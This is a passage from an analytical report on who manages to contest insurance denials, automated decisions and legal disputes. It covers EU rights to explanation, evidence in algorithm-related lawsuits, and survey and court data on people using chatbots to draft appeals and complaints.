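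Others expect an appeal to fail. *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills* (Duffy, Frasco and Trish, 2024) surveyed 1,135 American adults, 203 of whom said their household had received a medical bill in the past year that they disagreed with or could not afford. About 62 percent of these households contacted the billing office. Among those that did not, 86 percent thought contacting the office would not change the bill, 34 percent felt uncomfortable doing so, 26 percent had no time and only 4 percent did not know how.

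That last figure seems to conflict with *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024), which found that more than half of the low-income adults who had not challenged a bill did not know their rights or whom to contact. But the questions differed. Almost anyone can find the phone number on a bill, while the word "challenge" suggests a formal right and a procedure.

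The pessimists in the survey by Duffy and colleagues may have underestimated their chances of getting a bill corrected. About 74 percent of people who contacted the office because they thought their bill contained a mistake got it corrected. Only 37 people were in this group, and those who were sure of a mistake were probably more likely to call. Still, people who could tell that their bill was wrong seem to have had a good chance of getting it fixed.

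### Income, education and race

The inequality starts before anyone appeals, because insurers deny a larger share of poorer patients' claims for preventive care. Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024), in *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, studied 1.5 million privately insured patients who had screenings, contraceptive care or wellness visits between 2017 and 2020. American law makes most such care free to the patient. Insurers denied 2.11 percent of claims from patients with household incomes under $30,000 and 1.02 percent from those with $100,000 or more.

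News reports usually put this difference at 43 percent, a figure from a statistical model that compares patients with the same insurer, area and type of service. The odds of a denial (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were 43 percent higher for the poorest patients. Without these adjustments, their denial rate was about twice as high. The adjusted figure is better for detecting whether insurers treat similar claims differently, but the unadjusted one is closer to what poor patients experience, because one effect of being poor is having a worse insurer.

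Denied claims were also more common among less educated patients, at 1.79 percent for those with at most a high school education and 1.14 percent for those with a college degree. This gap disappeared in the model, which adjusts for income and insurance. Education may therefore have no separate effect on denials, although it does affect people's incomes and which insurance they can get.

More denials do not always lead to more bills. UMass Amherst's *Study Finds Minorities More Likely to Have 'Free' Preventive Healthcare Denied* (2024) describes a related study in which patients with household incomes under $50,000 had 10.7 percent lower odds of having to pay for preventive care than high-income patients. Horný suggests that some protections for people on low incomes were working.

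When insurers denied a claim, patients with household incomes under $50,000 were the least likely to have anyone contest it. Insurers reversed about 48 percent of contested denials for this group and 52 percent for patients with incomes above $100,000, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Patients with lower incomes less likely to have insurance claim denials overturned* (2025). OR Manager reports that a successful challenge saved the patient $136 on average.

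In the *Health Affairs* paper, disadvantaged patients did not consistently fare worse. Education did not predict whether patients contested a denial or whether they won. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities were generally less likely to contest a denial but more likely to win when they did, though Black and Hispanic patients still got smaller reductions in what they owed than white patients.

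Horný and his colleagues suggest that some minority patients may have contested only denials that were obviously wrong, which would raise their success rate. Suppose insurers deny claims from 100 people in each of two groups. The first group contests 10 denials and wins 7, a success rate of 70 percent. The second contests 30 and wins 15, a rate of only 50 percent, but it gets more than twice as many denials reversed. A high success rate can therefore mean that people are giving up on cases they could win. It can also mean that an insurer made more blatant errors in handling their claims.

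### How small differences add up

Each step in a challenge multiplies the effect of the one before. If *d* is the share of claims that an insurer denies, *c* the share of those denials that somebody contests and *r* the share of challenges that succeed, then the share of claims that stay denied is

*d*(1 − *cr*)

The next table applies this to 100,000 preventive care claims from each income group, using the published denial and reversal rates. The contest rates of 22 and 28 percent are invented, to fall on either side of the overall rate of about 25 percent.

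| | Lower income | Higher income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims denied | 2,110 | 1,020 |
| Denials contested | 464 | 286 |
| Denials reversed | 223 | 149 |
| Claims that stay denied | 1,887 | 871 |
| Chance that a denial is reversed | 10.6% | 14.6% |

Higher-income and lower-income patients differ by only six percentage points in how often they contest denials and four points in how often they win. But together, these gaps make a higher-income patient's denial 38 percent more likely to be reversed.

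But they add little to the overall inequality, most of which comes from unequal denials. Lower-income patients start with 2.07 times as many denials as higher-income patients and end with 2.17 times as many, because most denials in both groups stand. If patients contested every denial and the success rates stayed the same, which is unlikely, 1,097 claims would stay denied in the lower-income group and 490 in the higher-income group. The difference between the groups would fall from 1,016 claims to 607, but the ratio would rise slightly to 2.24. Helping people appeal could therefore do a lot of good without making the outcomes more equal in relative terms.

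This calculation is rough because the denial rates and the reversal rates come from different sets of claims, and the studies used low-income cutoffs of $30,000 and $50,000 respectively.

### The people who help

The claims data do not show who started each challenge. Horný had assumed it was usually the patient, but later realised that a doctor's office also has a strong motive, because collecting from one insurer is easier than chasing many patients for small sums.

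This could explain why education made no difference. If the billing office does the work, it hardly matters whether the patient understands insurance. Education did seem to matter in the survey by Duffy and colleagues, where the household had to act. The predicted chance of contacting the billing office was 20 percent for people without a high school diploma and above 60 percent for every other group. However, only seven people without a diploma had a problem bill, so the true figure for that group could be almost anything below 50 percent. Financial literacy also predicted who made contact. Extroverts were more likely to do so, and agreeable people were less likely.

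Patients' access to this kind of help is unequal too. Horný told NEPM's *Low income patients more likely to have health claims denied research finds* (2025) that low-income patients may go to practices where one overwhelmed person does all the billing and makes mistakes, while richer patients use hospitals with large billing teams. Hoagland and colleagues found that doctors resubmitted only 32 percent of denied claims. A well-staffed practice may handle a denial without the patient ever learning of it, while patients of poorly staffed practices have to sort it out on their own time. Horný thinks people in low-wage jobs often cannot spend hours on the phone, and wants insurers to accept challenges through an online form at any hour.

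*Rationing by Inconvenience* (Yaver, 2024), which draws on a survey of 1,340 adults and 110 interviews, also argues that the administrative burden of appeals falls unevenly on patients and widens the gap between those who can use their insurance and those who cannot.

Patients in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups describe how much expert help can matter. One man, Nathan, spent months disputing a bill for genetic tests during his wife's cancer treatment, and got eight different answers when he asked eight people the same question. The insurer agreed to pay for part of the testing after the couple's oncologist sent further evidence that it was necessary. Some states also run consumer assistance programmes that help with such disputes. Connecticut's programme recovered $4.3 million for patients in 2021, but federal funding for these programmes has ended and 20 states have no such programme.

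Intermediaries also matter outside health insurance. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied how people follow up and contest decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. They found that people faced serious barriers to using their rights and relied on intermediaries to get past them. Bismillah Bee's challenge in Hyderabad followed the same pattern. Two people with the same knowledge can therefore differ in their ability to contest a decision if only one of them has such help. Software that drafts appeals may replace some of this help, but a clinic's billing staff can also see the patient's records and know whom to call.

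### Rights under European law

The European Union gives people some rights to contest automated decisions directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

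The word "solely" excludes many decisions. If a bank clerk formally approves each refusal that a model recommends, the bank can argue that a human made the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court limited this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that automated credit scoring can itself count as a decision under Article 22. Stewart notes that the court did not address whether people may test the scoring system.

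Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes using an AI system's output. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, in areas such as hiring, credit and welfare benefits. A person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

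Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems. For uses such as credit and benefits, those rules would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, this would probably delay the right in practice too.

Article 22 might not cover someone like Bee, whom an official refused on the advice of a matching system, but she would have a good claim to an explanation under Article 86. She could learn about the car from that explanation. Article 86 does not by itself give her a forum to dispute it, so she would have to rely on other law for that.

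### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

Stewart identifies five things whose absence can make a challenge fail: a reason for the decision, evidence, a forum, standards and a remedy. He argues that laws and research focus on the lack of a reason, and that the lack of evidence deserves more attention. To test whether explanations help people win, he collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people had challenged an algorithm's part in a decision about work, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, benefits or online content.

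He coded each case by how much evidence the challengers obtained. *Full* access meant they had the system's input data, its outputs, and either its logic or enough comparable cases to test it. *Partial* access meant they had outputs or could infer patterns from data about many people. A case counted as a success if it ended in a favourable judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

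| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Any access (full or partial) | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2023 because it could examine outputs across many applicants and show that the company's software filtered out older people. By contrast, a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a risk score, and he could not see how the system weighted its inputs or compare himself with similar defendants. The state's supreme court upheld the use of the score in 2016.

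All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms, which a US law, Section 230, shields from liability for much of what their users post. The challengers had plenty of evidence about the algorithms but no legal claim that it could support.

The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with access to evidence, those who had received a detailed explanation and those who had received none both succeeded 94 percent of the time. The four challengers who got a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all lost.

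These results do not show that access to evidence causes success, and Stewart does not claim that they do. He lists several selection effects. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the records. People who get evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, in which case the strength of the claim would explain both the access to evidence and the win.

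The way he found and coded the cases may exaggerate the pattern further. His sources included regulators' published enforcement actions, settlements and formal findings, which are successes almost by definition, and regulators nearly always have access to evidence. In doubtful cases, he coded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that the system was biased. Specific claims are more likely to win however people arrive at them, so his measure of access partly measures the quality of the argument.

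Stewart did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 of the cases two weeks later, he gave the same answer on access in 94 percent of them, which shows that he was consistent but not that another researcher would agree. One of his tables also lists 13 resolved cases without access instead of 11. Because so few cases without access were resolved, the gap between success rates of 9 percent without access and 93 percent with it is less certain than it looks, and the unresolved cases could change it a great deal. If all 17 unresolved cases without access succeeded and all 31 with access failed, the rates would be 64 and 72 percent, though that is very unlikely.

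The most relevant figures for unequal contesting are about who lacked evidence:

| Who brought the case | Resolved cases | Without access to evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies | 34 | 0 |
| Public interest groups, unions and academics | 55 | 4 (7%) |
| Private lawyers and people representing themselves | 32 | 9 (28%) |

Even the last group includes only people who made a formal challenge. Someone who had no lawyer and did not know how the system worked would usually have dropped out much earlier.

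### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes that anyone who receives an adverse automated decision should be able to submit edited versions of their data and see whether the result changes. They would have 30 days to ask for access and could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made the decision. The organisation would not have to reveal how the model works.

He imagines Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 in a hiring system with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. Applicants would have grounds for appeal if the result flipped from rejection to acceptance, if their ranking changed by a large amount, or if several smaller changes fit a known pattern of discrimination. None of these would automatically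 reverse the decision.

Here Maria chooses which fact to change, instead of the employer, who chooses it in a counterfactual explanation. She can therefore look for the reason that the employer would prefer not to mention.

To use this right well, though, Maria has to guess what might have counted against her. A well-informed applicant might think to test her graduation year, while another might test only her typing speed and conclude that the decision was fair. Stewart accepts that the proposal could reproduce existing inequalities. He wants the organisation to run a standard set of tests on request and report the results in plain language, and publicly funded services to handle harder cases. He points out that in American housing, trained testers from civil rights groups look for discrimination, rather than the home seekers themselves. With the standard tests, Maria would at least have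 to ask for the report and read it.

The right would also have limited use against wrong data. Bee could have removed the car from her file and seen the refusal turn into an approval, but she would still have had to prove that the car was not hers. And an organisation could cheat by making its system behave better during tests, as carmakers have done with emissions, so regulators would have to run unannounced tests of their own.

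### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations may even reduce the number of people who appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and some no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales:

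| | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers present this as good news for courts, and it may be. If people appeal because they wrongly suspect that a computer picked the result at random, an explanation saves them time and money. Respectful treatment also has value even when it corrects no errors.

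But the same numbers could mean that people gave in without being any better able to judge the ruling. This is plausible because people who received an explanation felt that the court respected them, and this feeling accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. People can feel respected just as easily when the ruling being explained is mistaken. In the tutoring experiment described earlier, written explanations made people more likely to accept GPT-4's wrong answers.

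To test whether explanations help people understand a ruling or just lead them to accept it, researchers could vary whether the ruling is correct. If explanations helped people understand, they would discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against visibly flawed ones. If they just led people to accept rulings, appeals would fall in both cases. Comparing people by education would also help, because a flawed explanation may reassure people who miss the flaw and make those who spot it more determined to appeal.

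The effect should not be overstated, because participants only imagined losing. Stated intentions are a poor guide to whether people will appeal, given how few people with denied insurance claims do. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. Still, the finding suggests that if appeals fall after an institution starts explaining its decisions, this is weak evidence that the decisions have improved.

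### When human review adds errors

Most proposals for contesting AI decisions end with a human reviewer, who may reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones. This problem becomes more serious as the system becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to reverse by mistake.

In an invented example, a system refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer reverses 60 percent of the wrong refusals she sees and 10 percent of the correct ones.

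| Whose cases she reviews | Wrong refusals reviewed | Correct refusals reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's | 100 | 900 | 60 | 90 |
| Those of people who appeal, if they can often tell when a refusal is wrong | 30 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Those of people who appeal, if they cannot tell | 10 | 90 | 6 | 9 |

Reviewing everyone's decision adds more errors than it removes, even though the reviewer is right far more often than not. Appeals can solve this problem if people can tell when a refusal is wrong, because those wrongly refused are then more likely to come forward. If they can't tell, most of the decisions they appeal will be correct, and the reviewer will again add more errors than she removes. A group that is worse at evaluating decisions will therefore benefit less from the same right to human review.

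Counting errors is too simple because wrongly refusing food to a poor family does much more harm than wrongly approving a family slightly above the income limit. If a wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong approval, reviewing all 1,000 cases becomes worthwhile, since correcting 60 wrong refusals outweighs adding 90 wrong approvals.

A reviewer may also uphold the system's decision, as Telangana officials often did even when people brought proof. An expert who disagrees with an AI is not necessarily right, since the physicists who marked GPT-6 Astra's answers had to correct some of their own solutions. Reviewers are likely to do best when an appeal gives them a fact the system did not have, such as the name of a car's real owner. If they have only the same file and a different opinion, they have much less reason to think they are correcting an error.

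## People who use AI to challenge decisions

A chatbot can turn a refusal letter and a few notes into a formal appeal within minutes. This reduces the administrative burden of appealing by cutting paperwork and perhaps some of what the claimant has to learn, though the claimant still has to wait, worry and answer questions. If AI helps people who write poorly or cannot afford a lawyer more than it helps everyone else, it should narrow the gap in who can contest decisions. Researchers know much more about how many people use AI this way than about who those people are.

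### What people ask chatbots to do

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations that people had with ChatGPT and other chatbots between 2023 and 2025. The conversations come from three public collections: chats by people who agreed to their release, chats from a site where visitors compare models, and chats that users shared through public links.

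Two language models classified each user message by whether it was political and what the user wanted. Zu counted practical dealings with public institutions as political, such as asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to an agency. On 3,000 messages that people had also labeled, the main model's labels matched theirs 85 percent of the time for whether a message was political, but only about 64 percent for its purpose.

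Political content appeared in 3.9 percent of conversations, and most of it was practical. Of 248,935 political messages, 64.7 percent asked for information or an explanation, 13.0 percent asked for help with writing, and 11.8 percent asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Only 9.4 percent expressed an opinion or argued a point. In the largest collection, government services came up in 18.7 percent of political conversations and elections in 4.8 percent.

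People use chatbots to deal with institutions, but few of these messages are clearly about challenging a decision. Explicit requests for help with an agency or a legal matter, together with party organising and mobilisation, made up just over 1 percent of the messages. Some appeals are probably counted in the writing category, which also includes every other kind of political text. The collections are not random samples of chatbot users, and they do not record anyone's education or whether an appeal succeeded.

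### Complaints about financial companies

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies to the companies and publishes many of them. Each record includes the company's response and the complainant's postal area, so researchers can study where people use AI and whether it helps.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, studied 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024. They did not try to decide whether any particular complaint was written with AI. Instead, they compared how often words appear in human text from before ChatGPT and in AI text, and worked out which mixture of the two best matched the new complaints. For a single word, the idea is

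*f* = (1 − *α*)*h* + *αm*

where *h* is how often the word appears in human sentences, *m* how often it appears in AI sentences, *f* how often it appears in the new complaints, and *α* the share of AI text. If a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 6 percent of AI sentences and 2 percent of the new ones, *α* is 20 percent. The real method combines many words.

By August 2024, the estimated share was 17.7 percent. When Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they had made, its estimates were about two percentage points too high. The method also misses AI text that people have edited heavily.

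In areas with fewer graduates than the median for their state, the AI share reached 19.9 percent, compared with 17.4 percent in areas with more. This is the reverse of the pattern in American surveys of AI use at work. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI writing tools may be equalising consumer complaints. However, an area's average does not reveal which of its residents used AI, as these invented figures show:

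| | Complaints by graduates | Complaints by others | Share of all complaints using AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less educated area | 300, of which 40% use AI | 700, of which 10% use AI | 19% |
| More educated area | 600, of which 25% use AI | 400, of which 5% use AI | 17% |

People in the less educated area use AI more, but in both areas graduates are at least four times as likely to use it as their neighbours without degrees. People who complain to a federal agency may also not be typical of their area.

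Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, asked whether AI-written complaints succeed more often. They ran more than 1.1 million complaints through a commercial detector that scores each text separately. They labelled a complaint as AI-written if the detector gave at least a 99 percent probability that AI wrote it, and as human-written if it gave 5 percent or less. Among complaints sent after ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, for 49.3 percent of those labelled AI-written and 39.9 percent of those labelled human-written.

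People who use AI may differ from others in ways that affect their chances of relief. To account for this, Shin and colleagues used *instrumental variables*, which are factors that affect whether people use AI but should not affect the outcome in any other way. They chose two features of the complainant's area: how many households have internet access and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. With these variables, they estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

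Neither feature predicted relief before ChatGPT, which supports the method but does not prove it valid. For example, if advice centres in immigrant neighbourhoods started using AI and also got better at choosing cases, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of choosing better cases.

Three experiments with 1,010 people give firmer evidence that presentation matters. Participants imagined handling complaints for a company and rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to offer compensation. Their ratings were 0.17 to 0.32 points higher for complaints edited with ChatGPT than for the originals, although the facts were the same. Participants in two of the experiments had worked in finance.

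Shin and colleagues also estimate that people whose complaints were otherwise less likely to succeed were more likely to use AI, and they call AI an "equalizer". This estimate describes who adopts AI and does not show that disadvantaged people gain more from it than others. The researchers also did not know any individual's education.

Better presentation also helps people with weak complaints, so part of the gain may not come from correcting companies' mistakes. The gain also may not last. The data end in March 2024, when the detector flagged fewer than one complaint in ten. If companies grant relief to complaints that look better than the rest, the advantage will shrink as more people use AI, and complaints written without it will look worse than before.

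### Insurance appeals and medical bills

Several organisations now offer AI tools for appealing against health insurers' decisions. Stateline's *AI vs. AI* describes a free one from Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina. The tool analyses the patient's denial letter, searches the insurance policy and medical research, and drafts an appeal from what it finds. If an insurer refused a treatment as experimental, for instance, a good draft would quote the policy's definition of "experimental" and cite trials showing that the treatment does not meet it.

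This saves the patient from reading a long contract, but someone still has to check the draft. Carmel Shachar, a health law specialist at Harvard, told Stateline that a patient may be impressed by a letter and not notice that it misstates the medical facts. The tool therefore reduces the work of contesting a decision more than it reduces the need to evaluate the draft.

Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old public relations executive in Florida, learned two days before back surgery that his insurer would not pay for it. He appealed with his doctor and then sent a letter he had drafted with a chatbot, but both attempts failed. He then went to Sheer Health, a company that combines AI with human staff. It found a coding error in his medical records and dealt with the insurer, which approved the surgery about three weeks later.

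Another company, Claimable, charges $50 a case. Awesome Capital's *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026) reports that Claimable sends the appeal to the insurer and sometimes also to executives, politicians and journalists. Any success rate such a company publishes is self-reported and covers only people who chose to pay for an appeal. These people probably have stronger cases than the average patient with a denial, and many would have won without AI. To measure how much the tool adds, researchers would have to offer it to a random half of the patients with denials and compare the two halves.

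Given the average saving of $136 in the study by Horný and his colleagues, paying the $50 fee makes sense only if the tool raises the patient's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points. For a major operation, a much smaller improvement would be enough.

Many people ask a general chatbot. ChatGPT receives nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, according to an OpenAI report cited in HFMA's *Gen AI is coming for medical bills* (2026), though some are from people comparing plans.

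The Star's *Patients are using chatbots to fight medical bills, with mixed results* (2026), a reprint of an April 2026 New York Times article, describes Walter Kerr, who used Claude to help his partner challenge a $22,604 hospital bill. He found Claude useful but imperfect. Kerr is an executive at a development non-profit, so he was probably better placed than most people to judge its advice.

Experts who reviewed patients' chats for the newspaper found that the chatbots sometimes misunderstood the law or how insurers work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients use chatbots to fight medical bills*. An Arm and Leg's *Chatbots haven't totally nailed fighting medical bills* reports that the chatbots also regularly failed to mention charity care, the financial assistance for which many American patients qualify. This omission does most harm to poorer patients, who are most likely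 to qualify. It is also harder to question than a wrong statement, because patients are unlikely to ask about a programme they have never heard of.

### A tool for the people who help

Some tools are for people who help others challenge decisions. *FareShare* (2025) describes software for a drivers' organisation that helps people after Uber or Lyft deactivates their accounts, ending their work on the platform. A field representative helps the driver sign up, and the software collects her trip records through an outside data company. Staff enter the deactivation date. The software then estimates her lost wages and produces a report for her appeal.

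A driver who had been earning $900 a week and was locked out for six weeks, for example, would have lost about $5,400. Calculating this by hand from hundreds of trips is slow and prone to error. Trained staff run the software, so the driver does not have to write a prompt or check a chatbot's answer. Her education therefore matters much less, although she still has to find the organisation.

The report covers only the size of the loss. Someone still has to show that the platform was wrong to deactivate her.

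### Lawsuits without a lawyer

The best evidence on volume comes from American federal courts. For two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11 percent of non-prisoner civil cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share rose to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. That was 41,490 cases, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a clear account of the facts helps a lot, while patent and securities cases hardly changed.

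Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through an AI detector. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026, and it wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used a different method on 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers. It flagged complaints with a high combined score for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI models overuse. The flagged share rose by 9.8 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The self-represented share of all civil cases rose from 11.3 to 16.9 percent, so about a third of the later self-represented cases are beyond what the old rate would have produced. The rise in flagged complaints is too small to explain that whole increase. Either many people used AI in ways that don't show in the text, such as asking whether they had a case, or something besides AI contributed.

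More people are suing, but they are no more likely to win. Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days:

| Outcome for people without lawyers | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Because there are more cases, more people get something even though the percentages are steady. Settlements rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Some of these people may have had good claims that they could not previously have put into writing. Others may have received a small payment because fighting the case would have cost the defendant more.

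Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints that had ended, compared with 53.6 percent of similar unflagged ones. AI may have encouraged people to file weaker claims that would have lost with any draft, so it did not necessarily make the complaints worse. He describes the risk that AI will help people draft complaints without helping them get a remedy.

These results look less favourable than those for financial complaints, possibly because the forums differ. A company can grant a refund to anyone whose complaint persuades its staff. In court, clear writing is not enough, because a judge has to decide whether the law gives the person a claim at all, and the other side will point out whatever is missing.

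AI can also supply false legal support, such as invented cases. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, a median of 6.0 per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others, but this measure counts invented cases the same as real ones. Lawyers know they must look up every case and have databases for doing so, while a person without a lawyer may not be in the habit of checking or have access to those databases. Federal rules still allow judges to penalise anyone who files legal claims without a reasonable check, including people who represent themselves.

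Still, some judges see a benefit. In The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*, one judge said she could often follow people's arguments better when AI had helped write them, even though some filings contained errors.

Cohen-Sasson's data provide limited evidence about who the new litigants are. About 79 percent of flagged complaints came from people new to his sample, compared with 70 percent of other complaints, so habitual litigants do not explain the pattern. But the share of all self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

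Applying those percentages to his average quarterly totals gives a rise from about 1,760 to 2,310 cases with a waiver (31 percent) and from about 2,400 to 4,120 cases without one (72 percent). More poor people are reaching court, but the increase is much larger among people who can pay. A fee waiver is only a rough sign of poverty, and the records do not include education.

### How institutions respond

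AI makes legal documents easier to write, but answering them may still take a lot of work. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), written from a defence firm's perspective, explains that lawyers have to respond to every claim and check every citation, even in a complaint copied from a template. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases now produce 23.3 court record entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. Together with the increase in cases, this raised the total number of entries per court by 158 percent. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, has called the surge "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

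When AI-written stories flooded the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* in 2023, its editors temporarily stopped accepting submissions. Courts cannot stop accepting cases, and insurers and public agencies usually have a legal duty to consider appeals. But they can automate their replies, charge higher fees or tighten the rules.

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, told Rogin, Mufson and Immell in *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* that she worries about an "arms race". She fears that insurers will use AI to identify patients who are unlikely to appeal and deny their claims. If an institution also uses AI to read appeals, small differences in wording could affect the decision. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines this risk for complaints to banks, where a model might treat two people with the same facts differently because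 of how they write.

Fees discourage frivolous appeals, but they also deter people with good cases and little money. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, about twice the median filing fee in state courts. Waivers protect the poorest people but not those who earn slightly too much to qualify.

Stricter rules can have a similar effect. A court could require everyone to certify that they have checked each citation, which is harder for a claimant without a legal database than for a lawyer. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) reports that officials in India already reject many consumer complaints because the complainant chose the wrong forum or did not meet a legal requirement, and it presents a chatbot meant to prevent these mistakes. AI may help people satisfy complicated rules, but if institutions add rules in response to AI, anyone without a good AI tool will be worse off than before.

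Institutions could instead offer AI help themselves. Shin and colleagues suggest that the CFPB build AI writing assistance into its complaint form, so that people don't have to find a tool on their own. They also want regulators to check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike. They warn companies against discounting complaints that look AI-written, because they estimate that the people who send them would have had lower chances of relief without AI.

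### When appeals double but review capacity does not

The effect of more appeals depends on how an institution chooses which ones to review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency can properly review 300 appeals a month. It receives 100 from less educated people and 200 from more educated people. Half the appeals in each group are justified, and reviewers always decide correctly. AI tools then lead both groups to send twice as many appeals of the same quality.

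| | Appeals: less educated | Appeals: more educated | Reviewed: less educated | Reviewed: more educated | Won: less educated | Won: more educated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| After, reviewed by lottery | 200 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| After, reviewed if people keep calling | 200 | 400 | 60 | 240 | 30 | 120 |

With a lottery, each group wins as often as before, but people who would have appealed anyway lose out. Their justified appeals used to be certain to win and now have a one in two chance. If only a quarter of the extra appeals were justified, total wins would fall from 150 to about 112, because reviewers would spend more of their time on appeals that fail.

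The less educated do worse in the last row, where the agency gives priority to people who call repeatedly or have a professional call for them. More educated people do this more often. The less educated send twice as many appeals as before but win 20 fewer. A fee could have the same effect. If it deterred 70 percent of less educated appellants and 40 percent of more educated ones, the agency would receive the 300 appeals it can handle, and the less educated would again win 30 and the more educated 120.

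Federal courts do not seem to have reached a limit yet on how many self-represented cases they can handle. Shah and Levy found that the number of these cases ending within 180 days rose from about 2,000 to more than 4,000 a quarter, and that cases took no longer than before. But judges may be working harder or giving each case less attention, neither of which would be visible in how long cases take.

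An agency can also shorten the queue without turning anyone away. If 200 of the 600 appeals result from the same faulty data match, it can correct the match once and reopen every affected case, including those of people who never appealed.

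## What unequal understanding means for democratic oversight

An agency will correct a faulty data match only if somebody notices it and can make the agency act. In a democracy, that task falls partly to legislators and the voters who elect them, most of whom will never learn how data matching works. Long before governments used AI, political scientists were asking how much citizens must know for oversight to work.

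### How much citizens need to know

Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most voters have no selfish reason to become well informed. Learning about policy takes time, and one vote almost never changes an election. In a simple form, studying an issue pays only if

*pB* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is what the voter gains if the better party wins, and *c* is the cost of working out which party that is. If *p* is one in a million and *B* is $10,000, the expected gain is one cent. Political scientists call the result *rational ignorance*. Some people follow politics anyway because they enjoy it or think they should, and they tend to have more education, so the ignorance is unequal.

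The same arithmetic gives a very different result for someone challenging a decision about herself. If a $5,000 benefit is at stake and an afternoon's reading raises her chance of winning by ten percentage points, the reading is worth $500 to her. People therefore have good reason to find out how a system treated them, but very little to find out how it treats everyone else. Bismillah Bee had to find out whose car was on her file, but she had nothing to gain from finding out how many other families had a stranger's car on theirs.

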